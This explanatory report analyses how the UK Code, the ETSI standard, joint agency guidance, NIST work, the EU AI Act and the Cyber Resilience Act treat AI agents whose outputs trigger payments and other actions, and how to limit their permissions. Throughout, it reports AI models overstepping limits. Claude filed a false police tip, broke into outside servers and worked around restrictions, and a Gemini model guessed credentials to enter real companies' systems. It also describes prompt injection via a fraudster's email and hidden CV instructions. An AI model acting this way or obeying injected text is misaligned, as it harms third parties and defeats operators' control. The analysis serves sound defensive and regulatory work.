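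ETSI refers readers to a guide, TR 104 128, for examples of how to implement the provisions, and to a specification, TS 104 216, for how to assess conformity with them. The UK government also published an implementation guide alongside the Code, and kept the detail out of the Code because it did not want to be "prescriptive". These documents can give a willing company detailed advice, but they can't add a missing requirement. ETSI lists both of its companion documents among references that "are not required for conformance". If one of them advised verifying every payment order, a company could ignore that advice and still claim to meet the standard.

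### Risks to AI and risks from AI

The fraudster's email is a cyber attack, but it is less clear whether the Code and the standard apply when nobody attacks, such as when Claude filed the false tip in Philadelphia or when the accounts-payable system mistakes a reminder for a new invoice and pays for the chairs twice.

The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), which reports on the consultation over the draft Code, states in a footnote that the consultation was about cyber security risks *to* AI. It did not cover safety or "the cyber security risks that stem from AI", which other parts of government were handling. When respondents asked for provisions on ethics, bias and safety, the government declined because those subjects were out of scope. It also replaced the word "safety" with "security" in one provision of the draft.

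On a narrow reading, an unprompted harmful action falls outside both texts. A system that makes the same payment twice has malfunctioned, which is a matter of reliability or safety. An agent that breaks into another organisation's server without being asked is a cyber risk that stems from AI, which the government excluded in almost those words. In the consultation response, the government assigns research on "the capacity for systems to act autonomously and evade human oversight" to the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). ETSI's introduction keeps the original aim of protecting AI systems from cyber threats.

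One argument for the broad reading is that the exclusion appears in a footnote describing the consultation. The Code's introduction mentions risks "to AI", but the scope sections of the Code and the standard exclude only systems that academics build purely for research. The provisions also list unexpected inputs and AI system failure alongside adversarial attacks, and those words would add little if every case needed an attacker. The recommendation on analysing logs gives data drift, a gradual change in the data a model encounters, as one cause of unexpected behaviour, and drift doesn't require an attacker. Finally, the duties on permissions and logs apply before anyone knows whether a problem will come from fraud or a mistake.

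The broad reading fits the wording better than the narrow one does, but it fits the purpose less well. The choice makes only a modest difference for the company's own losses, because a duplicate payment is a system failure in ordinary English and the main controls are the same either way. It matters more when an agent harms somebody else. Nobody had attacked the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it would be odd to call what they did a failure to function, since they were competent at the task but had the wrong targets. A developer who took the narrow reading would have had no reason to include such an event in its threat model.

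Even on the broad view, the provisions do little for outsiders. Both texts recommend that Developers and System Operators support "Affected Entities" during and after a security incident. But they define these as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", which presumably means indirectly affected. Taken literally, this definition excludes the Philadelphia police, who received the false tip directly.

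Risks to an AI system and risks from it are hard to separate when its outputs trigger actions. If a fraudster's email hijacks a company's accounts-payable system, the attack is a risk to the company's AI until the model writes the tool call, and it becomes a risk from the AI once the harness sends the payment order to the bank.

### Guidance written for agents

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies. The guidance covers threats to agents, weaknesses within them, and "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour", including those that come from "integrations and downstream use". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, co-authored it, although the British government had set aside risks that stem from AI fifteen months earlier.

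The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Several of their examples involve no attacker. An agent tasked with maximising uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. A small coordination flaw among closely linked agents might make them pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system is overloaded. Some agents might then invent results that others accept as true. When several agents with limited roles share payment approvals, people may be unable to tell which one caused a wrong payment.

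The recommendations cover an agent's design, development, deployment and operation, and the agencies note at each stage whether the main audience is developers, vendors or operators. The agencies call for the missing check in the form of "centralised policy decision points for each action", which means that software decides whether to allow each action as it comes up. Their example is a customer-support agent whose permissions are checked only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old approvals, and the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh decision each time.

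The agencies also recommend that a human approve every high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Both recommendations apply before the action takes effect, and no provision of the Code or the ETSI standard clearly applies at that stage.

A decision on each action might not prevent the loss of the £4,800, though. The agencies describe it mainly as a way to verify "identity and authorisation". The hijacked accounts-payable system has a genuine identity and is authorised to pay invoices, so it might well pass. The agencies also recommend confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources, which is closer to checking whether the account number really belongs to the chair supplier. But they present this as part of monitoring the agent's behaviour, and they don't specify that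 it has to happen before the payment is made.

The guidance is also narrower in one respect than ETSI's standard, because it deals primarily with agents built on large language models. It is therefore of little use to a company whose accounting software pays every invoice that scores above 0.95. ETSI's standard covers that arrangement but lacks the check that the guidance contains.

The guidance also has no list of requirements that an auditor could certify a company against. The agencies refer to "the immaturity of relevant standards" for AI agents, and they list both the UK Code and the ETSI standard as further reading.

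### NIST's work on agents

NIST has come closest to defining these outputs by their effects. In January 2026 CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking tests, issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. It covers only agents that can affect "external state", meaning "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". A payment, a deleted record and a submitted police form would all meet that definition.

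NIST divided the new risks into three groups: attacks, such as indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of training data; models in which somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor; and *uncompromised* models whose behaviour nonetheless threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance because a model satisfies the letter of its goal through a loophole. Protecting those three properties is the traditional aim of information security, and a duplicate payment or an altered record damages integrity whether or not a fraudster is involved. Harm without an attacker can therefore fall within the ordinary meaning of security, which weakens the case for the narrow reading of the UK texts, at least in principle.

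NIST's call for evidence excluded general information about chatbots, or about systems that retrieve documents to answer questions and "are not orchestrated to act autonomously", unless it bore directly on the security of agents. This might have excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot, despite the EchoLeak vulnerability. NIST also excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

NIST issued a request for information, which imposes no duties on anyone, that included questions about approvals for consequential actions and ways to undo what an agent has done. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to provide guidance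 on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

The part of NIST's programme most likely to produce something an auditor could use is its set of control overlays. NIST already publishes a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, SP 800-53, and an overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to one kind of technology. The project described in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is to produce five: for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. (A presidential order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project accordingly.)

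NIST has made slow progress on its overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026, but as of 20 October 2026 it listed no draft of either overlay for agents.

If NIST finishes all five overlays, they could close the gap between the agent guidance and the ETSI standard. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, which sets out what each overlay is for, describes agents as systems that make decisions and take action with limited human supervision. It classes automated decision-making in business workflows, such as credit underwriting, as predictive AI. The accounts-payable agent would fit the description of agents, and the invoice-scoring model would count as predictive AI.

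NIST is also working on narrower parts of the problem. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorisation, which bears on how a connected system identifies what it is dealing with. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that concentrates on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy will help people describe the fraudster's email in consistent terms, but it is not suited to actions that nobody prompted, because it classifies attacks.

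Those are the subject of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (October 2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The policies can be implicit, so if the action counts as significant, the definition could cover cases like the Philadelphia tip, where the written instructions didn't mention forms. It is an even better fit for the cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

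The ten practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A company with an accounts-payable system is not the kind of organisation they mainly address. The definition of a control incident also excludes ordinary errors. If the system misreads a reminder and pays for the chairs twice, the company loses £4,800, but this is not a control incident because the system stayed within its task and did not get around any of the company's controls.

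## What binding law requires

The UK Code, the ETSI standard and the agencies' guidance are voluntary, but two European Union laws are binding. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) covers AI systems and the general-purpose models on which many of them run. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they use AI.

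These laws can apply to British companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, and to systems whose outputs people use in the EU. If the vendor of the accounts-payable system also sells it to a firm in Dublin, then under the Act the vendor is a *provider* (the party that places the system on the market) and the Dublin firm is a *deployer* (the party that uses it).

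### Outputs that influence an environment

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs what outputs to produce, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and says these outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition clearly covers a payment order, which changes a bank's ledger; a command to a factory valve, which changes something physical; and the invoice-matching score of 0.97, which is a prediction.

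The Act doesn't define "agent". In its answer to the question *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission describes agents as able to execute actions, for instance by "issuing function calls", and concludes that the existing definitions cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the phrase about influencing environments in the Act's definition of an AI system captures exactly what distinguishes agents from models that only produce text. That seems too generous, because a chatbot's advice can also influence an environment through the person who follows it. The definition covers outputs that trigger actions but doesn't distinguish them from other outputs, and meeting the definition doesn't by itself create a security duty under the Act.

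### What makes a system high-risk

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. A system may also be high-risk if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples.

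Paying suppliers is not among these uses. Nannini and colleagues describe a finance agent almost identical to the accounts-payable system. It extracts data from PDF invoices, compares them with purchase orders and triggers payment. In their analysis, this agent becomes high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness.

The classification therefore has little to do with whether a system can act on its own. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it only shows a list to a recruiter, while the accounts-payable agent is not, although it can send money to strangers. This is because the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and by that measure a person unfairly refused a job has lost more than a company that overpaid an invoice. But the classification doesn't always follow that reasoning. A bank's fraud model can freeze a customer's card and leave them unable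 to buy food, yet Annex III expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its entry on creditworthiness.

A general-purpose agent is harder to classify, because a customer might use it to pay invoices one day and sort CVs the next. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service alike. A disclaimer doesn't prevent that classification if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that sells a product only for invoices is much less likely to face this classification.

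### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

Suppose the vendor also builds a hiring agent that reads job applications, ranks them and emails rejections. This agent is high-risk, so Article 15 requires it to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life.

In the adopted text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers robustness and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. Some commentators, including Nannini and colleagues, cite paragraph 4 for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity was paragraph 4 in the Commission's 2021 proposal, before lawmakers added a paragraph on benchmarks.

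Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that result from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. These requirements apply even when there is no attacker. If the hiring agent misreads a spreadsheet column and emails rejections to everyone on the shortlist, that is a robustness failure. Article 15 covers failures with and without an attack, in separate paragraphs, whereas the British texts leave it unclear whether they cover harm without an attack.

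Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through vulnerabilities. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV to get ranked first is making such an attempt. The paragraph also lists AI-specific attacks that providers must address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Prompt injection fits the third item reasonably well, although the Act's terms for that item, "adversarial examples or model evasion", come from research on fooling classifiers.

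Neither paragraph requires anyone to check an action before another system carries it out. Providers can choose their own measures, which must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A regulator could argue that "appropriate" measures must include such a check for an agent that sends thousands of emails it can't take back. That argument depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted, but it is somewhat stronger than the equivalent one under the ETSI standard, because high-risk systems must also meet the Act's separate requirements on logging and human oversight (Articles 12 and 14).

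No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The duties for high-risk systems under Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

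Article 111 of the Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent that a private employer buys in 2027 might therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. But vendors change agents often, and connecting one to a new set of systems could well count as a significant change.

### How well Article 15 fits agents

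Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents poorly because it assumes AI systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a clear division of responsibility. Agents, they say, strain all of these assumptions. They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. Claude performed much better in the second trial than in the first, at least in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An agent that passes a test in one place can fail in another where different people talk to it.

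One criticism of the accuracy requirement is that many of an agent's tasks have no correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. This is right about housing, but the criticism has less force for agents that do clerical work. Whether a company owes a supplier £4,800 and whether an account belongs to that supplier are questions with correct answers.

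They think the requirement of consistency adds little. The Act doesn't define it, and people usually assess it by measuring how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, so it has the same weaknesses as those measures. They base this on *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), which also finds shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

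Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most promising requirement, but find that the Act frames it narrowly in terms of technical faults. In practice, this framing suggests backup systems, safeguards that block low-confidence outputs, and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. None of these would stop the fraudulent chair payment, because no component failed.

They also find that paragraph 5's list of attacks is "not well-suited to AI agents". The list focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, and omits cases in which harmless-looking actions add up to something harmful. The fraudster's email worked this way, since updating a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are both routine.

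This objection is weaker than it sounds because the list is not exhaustive. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the general wording of paragraph 5 is broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation. The list will probably matter most as a starting point for engineers and auditors, who may well check only the items on it.

Nannini and colleagues take the Act as it stands and ask how the provider of an agent can comply with it. They identify nine types of agent and find that the applicable laws depend on where an agent works, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. Its internal design hardly matters. They conclude that a provider's first task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the accounts-payable system, part of that inventory might look like this:

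| Action | Connected system | Law that it may bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Reads suppliers' emails | Shared mailbox | GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the ePrivacy Directive on confidential communications |
| Emails a supplier about an invoice | Shared mailbox | AI Act, Article 50, on telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Changes a supplier's bank details | Supplier records | GDPR, if the supplier is a sole trader |
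| Orders a payment | Bank's interface | PSD2, the EU's directive on payment services |

The inventory is useful even apart from the law. Anyone filling in the last two rows would probably notice that one system can both change bank details and pay into the new account. The method works less well for an agent with a web browser, because nobody can list in advance every form the agent might submit. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip had this kind of gap.

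*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that providers cannot place high-risk agents on the EU market if they can't trace changes in the agents' behavior, because they can't show that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. An agent that accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools may gradually stop behaving as it did when its provider assessed it. Nannini and colleagues call this the present legal position, but they were writing in April 2026, four months before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The Omnibus has since moved that date, so their conclusion is better read as a forecast for December 2027.

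### An unfinished standard and preliminary guidance

The two analyses disagree mainly about how much the general wording of Article 15 can support, and a detailed standard could settle much of the disagreement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one, prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It is meant to become a harmonised standard, which means that once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers.

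In early 2026, prEN 18282 was still a confidential working draft that had not gone out for public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the AI Act standards in the last quarter of the year, and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January drafts, report that prEN 18282 flags open-ended code execution as a risk and gives the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not send or delete them. OWASP's list of threats to agentic applications came out too late to influence the draft. The draft could still change before publication.

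Other standards don't fill the gap in the meantime. The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 covers prompt injection and the escalation of privileges through chains of tools, but it is guidance and contains no testable requirements. The ETSI standard contains testable requirements, but its legal basis differs from that of prEN 18282. Nobody has published a mapping between the two, so a vendor that meets the ETSI standard would have to work out for itself how far this helps it comply with Article 15.

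The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". They had not advanced far by 16 November 2026, when the AI Act's Advisory Forum held its second meeting. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, presented topics it might want advice on. Members could choose to discuss AI companions or AI agents.

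The Act's rules on general-purpose models are further along, and providers of the most capable models must already assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including those that stem from a model's development. A voluntary code of practice lists loss of control as one of four such risks that all these providers should examine. These duties come closest to covering cases in which a model acts without instructions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes one such case at Google, in which a Gemini model guessed credentials during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of three real companies. Soares reports that legal experts question how far regulators' powers extend in such cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of those powers.

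Systemic risks are those with significant effects across the EU market or on society, so the duties to address them do little for a single firm that pays twice for the same order of chairs.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to any *product with digital elements*, whether or not it has a high-risk label. The term means software or hardware whose foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. Nannini and colleagues call the Act the EU product law "whose scope most naturally captures AI agents". A coding agent that a developer installs as an editor extension is a clear example.

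The Act may not cover an agent that customers use only through a website. It does cover a manufacturer's remote processing where the product needs it to work, so installed accounting software that calls the vendor's own servers is in scope, along with those servers. Two customers of the same vendor could therefore use the same model, with the same tools and the same bank key, and only the one that installed the software would have the Act's protection.

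Annex I of the Act contains the essential requirements. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and, where applicable, meet requirements that include the following:

- protect the product from unauthorised access, with controls such as authentication and access management
- protect data, commands, programs and settings from changes that the user has not authorised
- limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces
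- minimise the product's negative effects on the availability of services from other devices or networks
- record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as changes to data.

The requirement on access does little to prevent the chair payment, because the fraudster never logs in to anything. The requirement on unauthorised changes is more promising, because the system changed the bank details in the company's supplier records in response to a stranger's email, without the company's authorisation. The Act's test is whether the *user* authorised the change, and a company that asks software to pay its suppliers has not asked it to take bank details from strangers. This reading is plausible, though no court has tested it. It would also answer a manufacturer's objection that the system made the change itself with valid permissions, which is the confused deputy problem again.

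The requirement to limit attack surfaces supports the same conclusion. A mailbox open to the public is an external interface, and a tool that lets messages in it change payment details enlarges the attack surface.

The requirement on other devices and networks protects only *availability*, though it looks like the best match for action-triggering outputs because it concerns effects outside the product. An agent that floods a supplier's server with thousands of requests would breach it. A false payment order would not, because the bank's service keeps running normally, and the same applies to the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which didn't take their website offline.

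Like Article 15, none of these requirements mentions a check on each action. Nannini and colleagues also point out that, because of its purpose, the Act can require that an agent be secure against interference, but not that its normal operation cause no harm. It therefore mostly doesn't cover mistakes that no one instructed the agent to make, such as a duplicate payment.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act deems a product that is also a high-risk AI system to comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also show that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires, and the robustness requirement still applies separately. The installed version of the hiring agent could use this route. The declaration matters because, as Nannini and colleagues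 point out, the general technical standards under the Cyber Resilience Act deal with conventional weaknesses such as poor authentication and don't address prompt injection. A vendor that followed only those standards would have little evidence that its agent can resist a CV with hidden instructions.

Thirteen of the general standards are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before most of the Act starts to apply on 11 December 2027. Another 26 cover particular kinds of product, such as browsers and password managers, but none is for AI agents. The ETSI group working on the browser standard agreed to leave out browsers with agent features.

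The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

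If the fraudster's hidden instructions worked on the installed accounts-payable system, the vendor would probably have to report an actively exploited vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and susceptibility to injected instructions fits that definition. The vendor must report only once it knows about the attack, and the Act does not require the Dublin firm to tell it. An email that merely lied about the account number would be harder to call an exploited vulnerability, and a duplicate payment involves no exploitation. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would not have counted as actively exploited on the known facts, because Microsoft reported no use of it against customers.

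### The accounts-payable system under both laws

| Version of the product | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent, used only through a website | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Invoice agent, installed software | Does not apply | Reporting now; security requirements from 11 December 2027 |
| Invoice-scoring model in installed accounting software | Does not apply | Same as the installed agent |
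| Installed agent that also screens job applicants | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Same as the installed agent |

For the website version, neither law contains a security requirement that clearly covers the payment, and the AI Act has no rule on whether the agent may send £4,800 to an account it found in an email. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. When the agent emails a supplier about a missing delivery note, the clerk who reads the message should be able to learn that software wrote it. Article 50 also requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, with some exceptions, so the vendor may have to label the agent's emails. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, systems already on the market in August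 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

Data protection law covers some of what is left, because GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data whatever the product. Nannini and colleagues describe guidance on agents that the Spanish data protection authority published in February 2026. It advises that an agent without human oversight should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects individuals. The accounts-payable system reads emails from anyone, holds bank details and pays small invoices on its own, so it arguably does all three when a supplier is a sole trader. This guidance is the closest EU regulators have come to a rule about action-triggering outputs, but it is not binding and does not apply when the only victim is a company.

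The vendor's obligations can also depend on the buyer's industry. If the buyer were a bank, it would impose security and incident-reporting terms on the vendor by contract to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has governed technology risk in the EU financial sector since January 2025.

### Binding rules outside the EU

The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, a US federal law enacted in 2000, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records "without review or action by an individual" at the time. This definition covers both the accounts-payable agent and the rule that pays every invoice scoring above 0.95. The Act imposes no duty to secure such an agent. It uses the term to establish that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as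 the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful models and requires the largest of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Diverting a supplier's payment might well be theft, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

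## Limiting the permissions an AI system holds

Most of the standards, guidance and laws described so far require or recommend giving a system only the permissions its task needs. ETSI's standard makes this a requirement. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition of the six agencies' joint guidance, advises organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued similar interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to count every key, access grant and logged-in session as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage that could follow if the agent went wrong.

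### A separate identity

Giving the accounts-payable system the finance manager's login is the quickest way to connect it to the bank, but the bank would then record every payment as hers, and the system could do anything she can, which might include paying £100,000 invoices and viewing the payroll. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, calls this kind of credential sharing a common pattern. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

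A separate identity for the agent lets the bank apply different rules to the manager and the agent, and lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the manager. It doesn't make the system any less powerful.

The bank still has to decide what the agent may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the rules allow it.

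### A key with limits

A narrow credential can limit an agent by operation, resource, amount and time. For the accounts-payable system, the bank might hold a grant like this one (the field names are invented):

```json
{
  "agent": "accounts-payable-01",
  "on_behalf_of": "finance-department",
  "operation": "create_payment",
  "payees": "registered_suppliers",
  "max_amount_gbp": 5000,
  "max_payments_per_day": 4,
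  "expires": "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The `operation` field lets the agent create payments but not add payees or raise its own limits. `payees` refers to a list held by the bank that the agent can't edit. The next two fields cap the size and number of payments. The grant expires at six in the evening, after which the harness must obtain a new one.

An ordinary API key, a fixed password that one program uses to call another, can't carry limits like these. According to NIST, such keys give broad access to a service and work for anyone who gets hold of them. People also leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many services instead use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account through tokens. Traditional OAuth tokens carry only coarse permissions, such as "payments", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed ones.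 Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes the sender prove that it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a thief can't use the token without that key.

Expiry dates and proof of possession protect against token theft, but not against the fraudster's email, because a hijacked system uses its own valid token during working hours. Only the limits on operation, payee and amount help when the system itself does the wrong thing.

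### Delegation

An agent often works for someone whose permissions go far beyond what the task requires. When a finance manager asks an agent to pay this week's invoices, she needs to give it permission to pay them, but not her permission to edit suppliers' records.

The reverse problem arises when the agent has more access than the person using it. Suppose the company lets every department head ask the system about invoices. A system that can read all of them might show the legal department's bills to the head of marketing, who isn't allowed to see them. Nannini and colleagues therefore treat it as a basic requirement that an agent's actions not exceed the requesting user's own access rights. The company's rules for the agent apply as well, so the permissions for any one request should be the overlap of the two sets:

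permissions for the request = what the user may do ∩ what the company lets the agent do

Agents also delegate to other agents, and permissions should shrink or stay the same at each hand-off. If the accounts-payable agent starts a second agent to read PDF invoices, the second agent needs only the PDFs, not the bank key. The Transaction Tokens specification is meant to carry information about permissions along the chain, so that each delegate receives less authority than the one before. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can also branch and merge, and an agent that receives rights from two others could end up with more than either of them.

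### Tools and code

The company can also remove tools. If the harness doesn't provide the model with an operation for changing bank details, a tool call for that operation fails.

Restricting an agent to a short list of approved tools works only if the agent has no other way to perform the operations the list is meant to prevent, and the ability to run code often provides one. For example, a vendor might let the agent write and run short programs to reconcile spreadsheets. If those programs run on a machine that has network access and holds the key for the bank's systems, they can send requests directly to the bank, including requests that no approved tool would make.

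The usual remedy is to run such code in a sandbox that contains no credentials and has no network connection. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends blocking connections by default and allowing only listed ones. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in a sandbox and get out.

Many agents run with much less isolation than this. NIST describes people who install agents on their own computers and let them act through their user accounts, with access to all their files and the same permissions. Many agents also get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to find and use outside tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that MCP servers, the programs that supply these tools, often run with broad access to the host machine. Another study they cite counted 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between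 November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

### Why the prompt is the wrong place for a limit

Writing "Never change a supplier's bank details" in the system's standing instructions enforces nothing, though it is much easier than changing the tools and the key. Nannini and colleagues call an instruction such as "do not delete files" a "natural language suggestion", which the model may ignore because of an injected instruction, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its training) or unexpected behaviour.

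The argument for limiting permissions starts from the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use. An injection attack works by getting the model to disregard its instructions, so a limit that exists only as an instruction fails in the case it was meant for. The limit must therefore be enforced where the model can't bypass it. For example, an agent that summarises emails should connect to the mailbox through a read-only interface, so that it can't delete or send emails whatever the prompt says. The same reasoning applies equally to systems outside the Act, such as an agent that pays for chairs.

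The company still has to choose whether to enforce a limit in the harness or at the bank. A £5,000 cap in the harness blocks larger payments made through the model's tool calls, but not those made by a thief with the key or by a program that contacts the bank directly. A cap at the bank blocks all three. But the bank has no access to the purchase orders, so the company must itself enforce any limit that depends on them.

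Some limits come from the design of the tool. In the tool call shown earlier, the model supplied the account number. If `create_payment` accepted only a supplier reference and an invoice number, ordinary code could look up the account, and a number copied from an email would never reach the bank.

The main practical objection is that connected systems don't always offer narrow permissions. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told NIST that agents require fine-grained results from access-management systems that are still maturing. If the bank offers only one kind of key, the company can keep it in a small separate program that forwards only permitted requests. This is better than relying on an instruction to the AI system, but somebody could still steal the broad key.

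### Which tools models choose

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use high-privilege tools when they don't need to. The study gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. It made the low-privilege tools fail occasionally with temporary faults such as connection errors, and counted how often a model used a high-privilege tool within five turns before trying every suitable low-privilege one.

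Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet never did so in business tasks, the category closest to paying invoices.

GPT-5.2 chose high-privilege tools more often when low-privilege tools failed. It chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Connection errors are common in live systems, so a test in which every tool works would probably make a model look better than it is.

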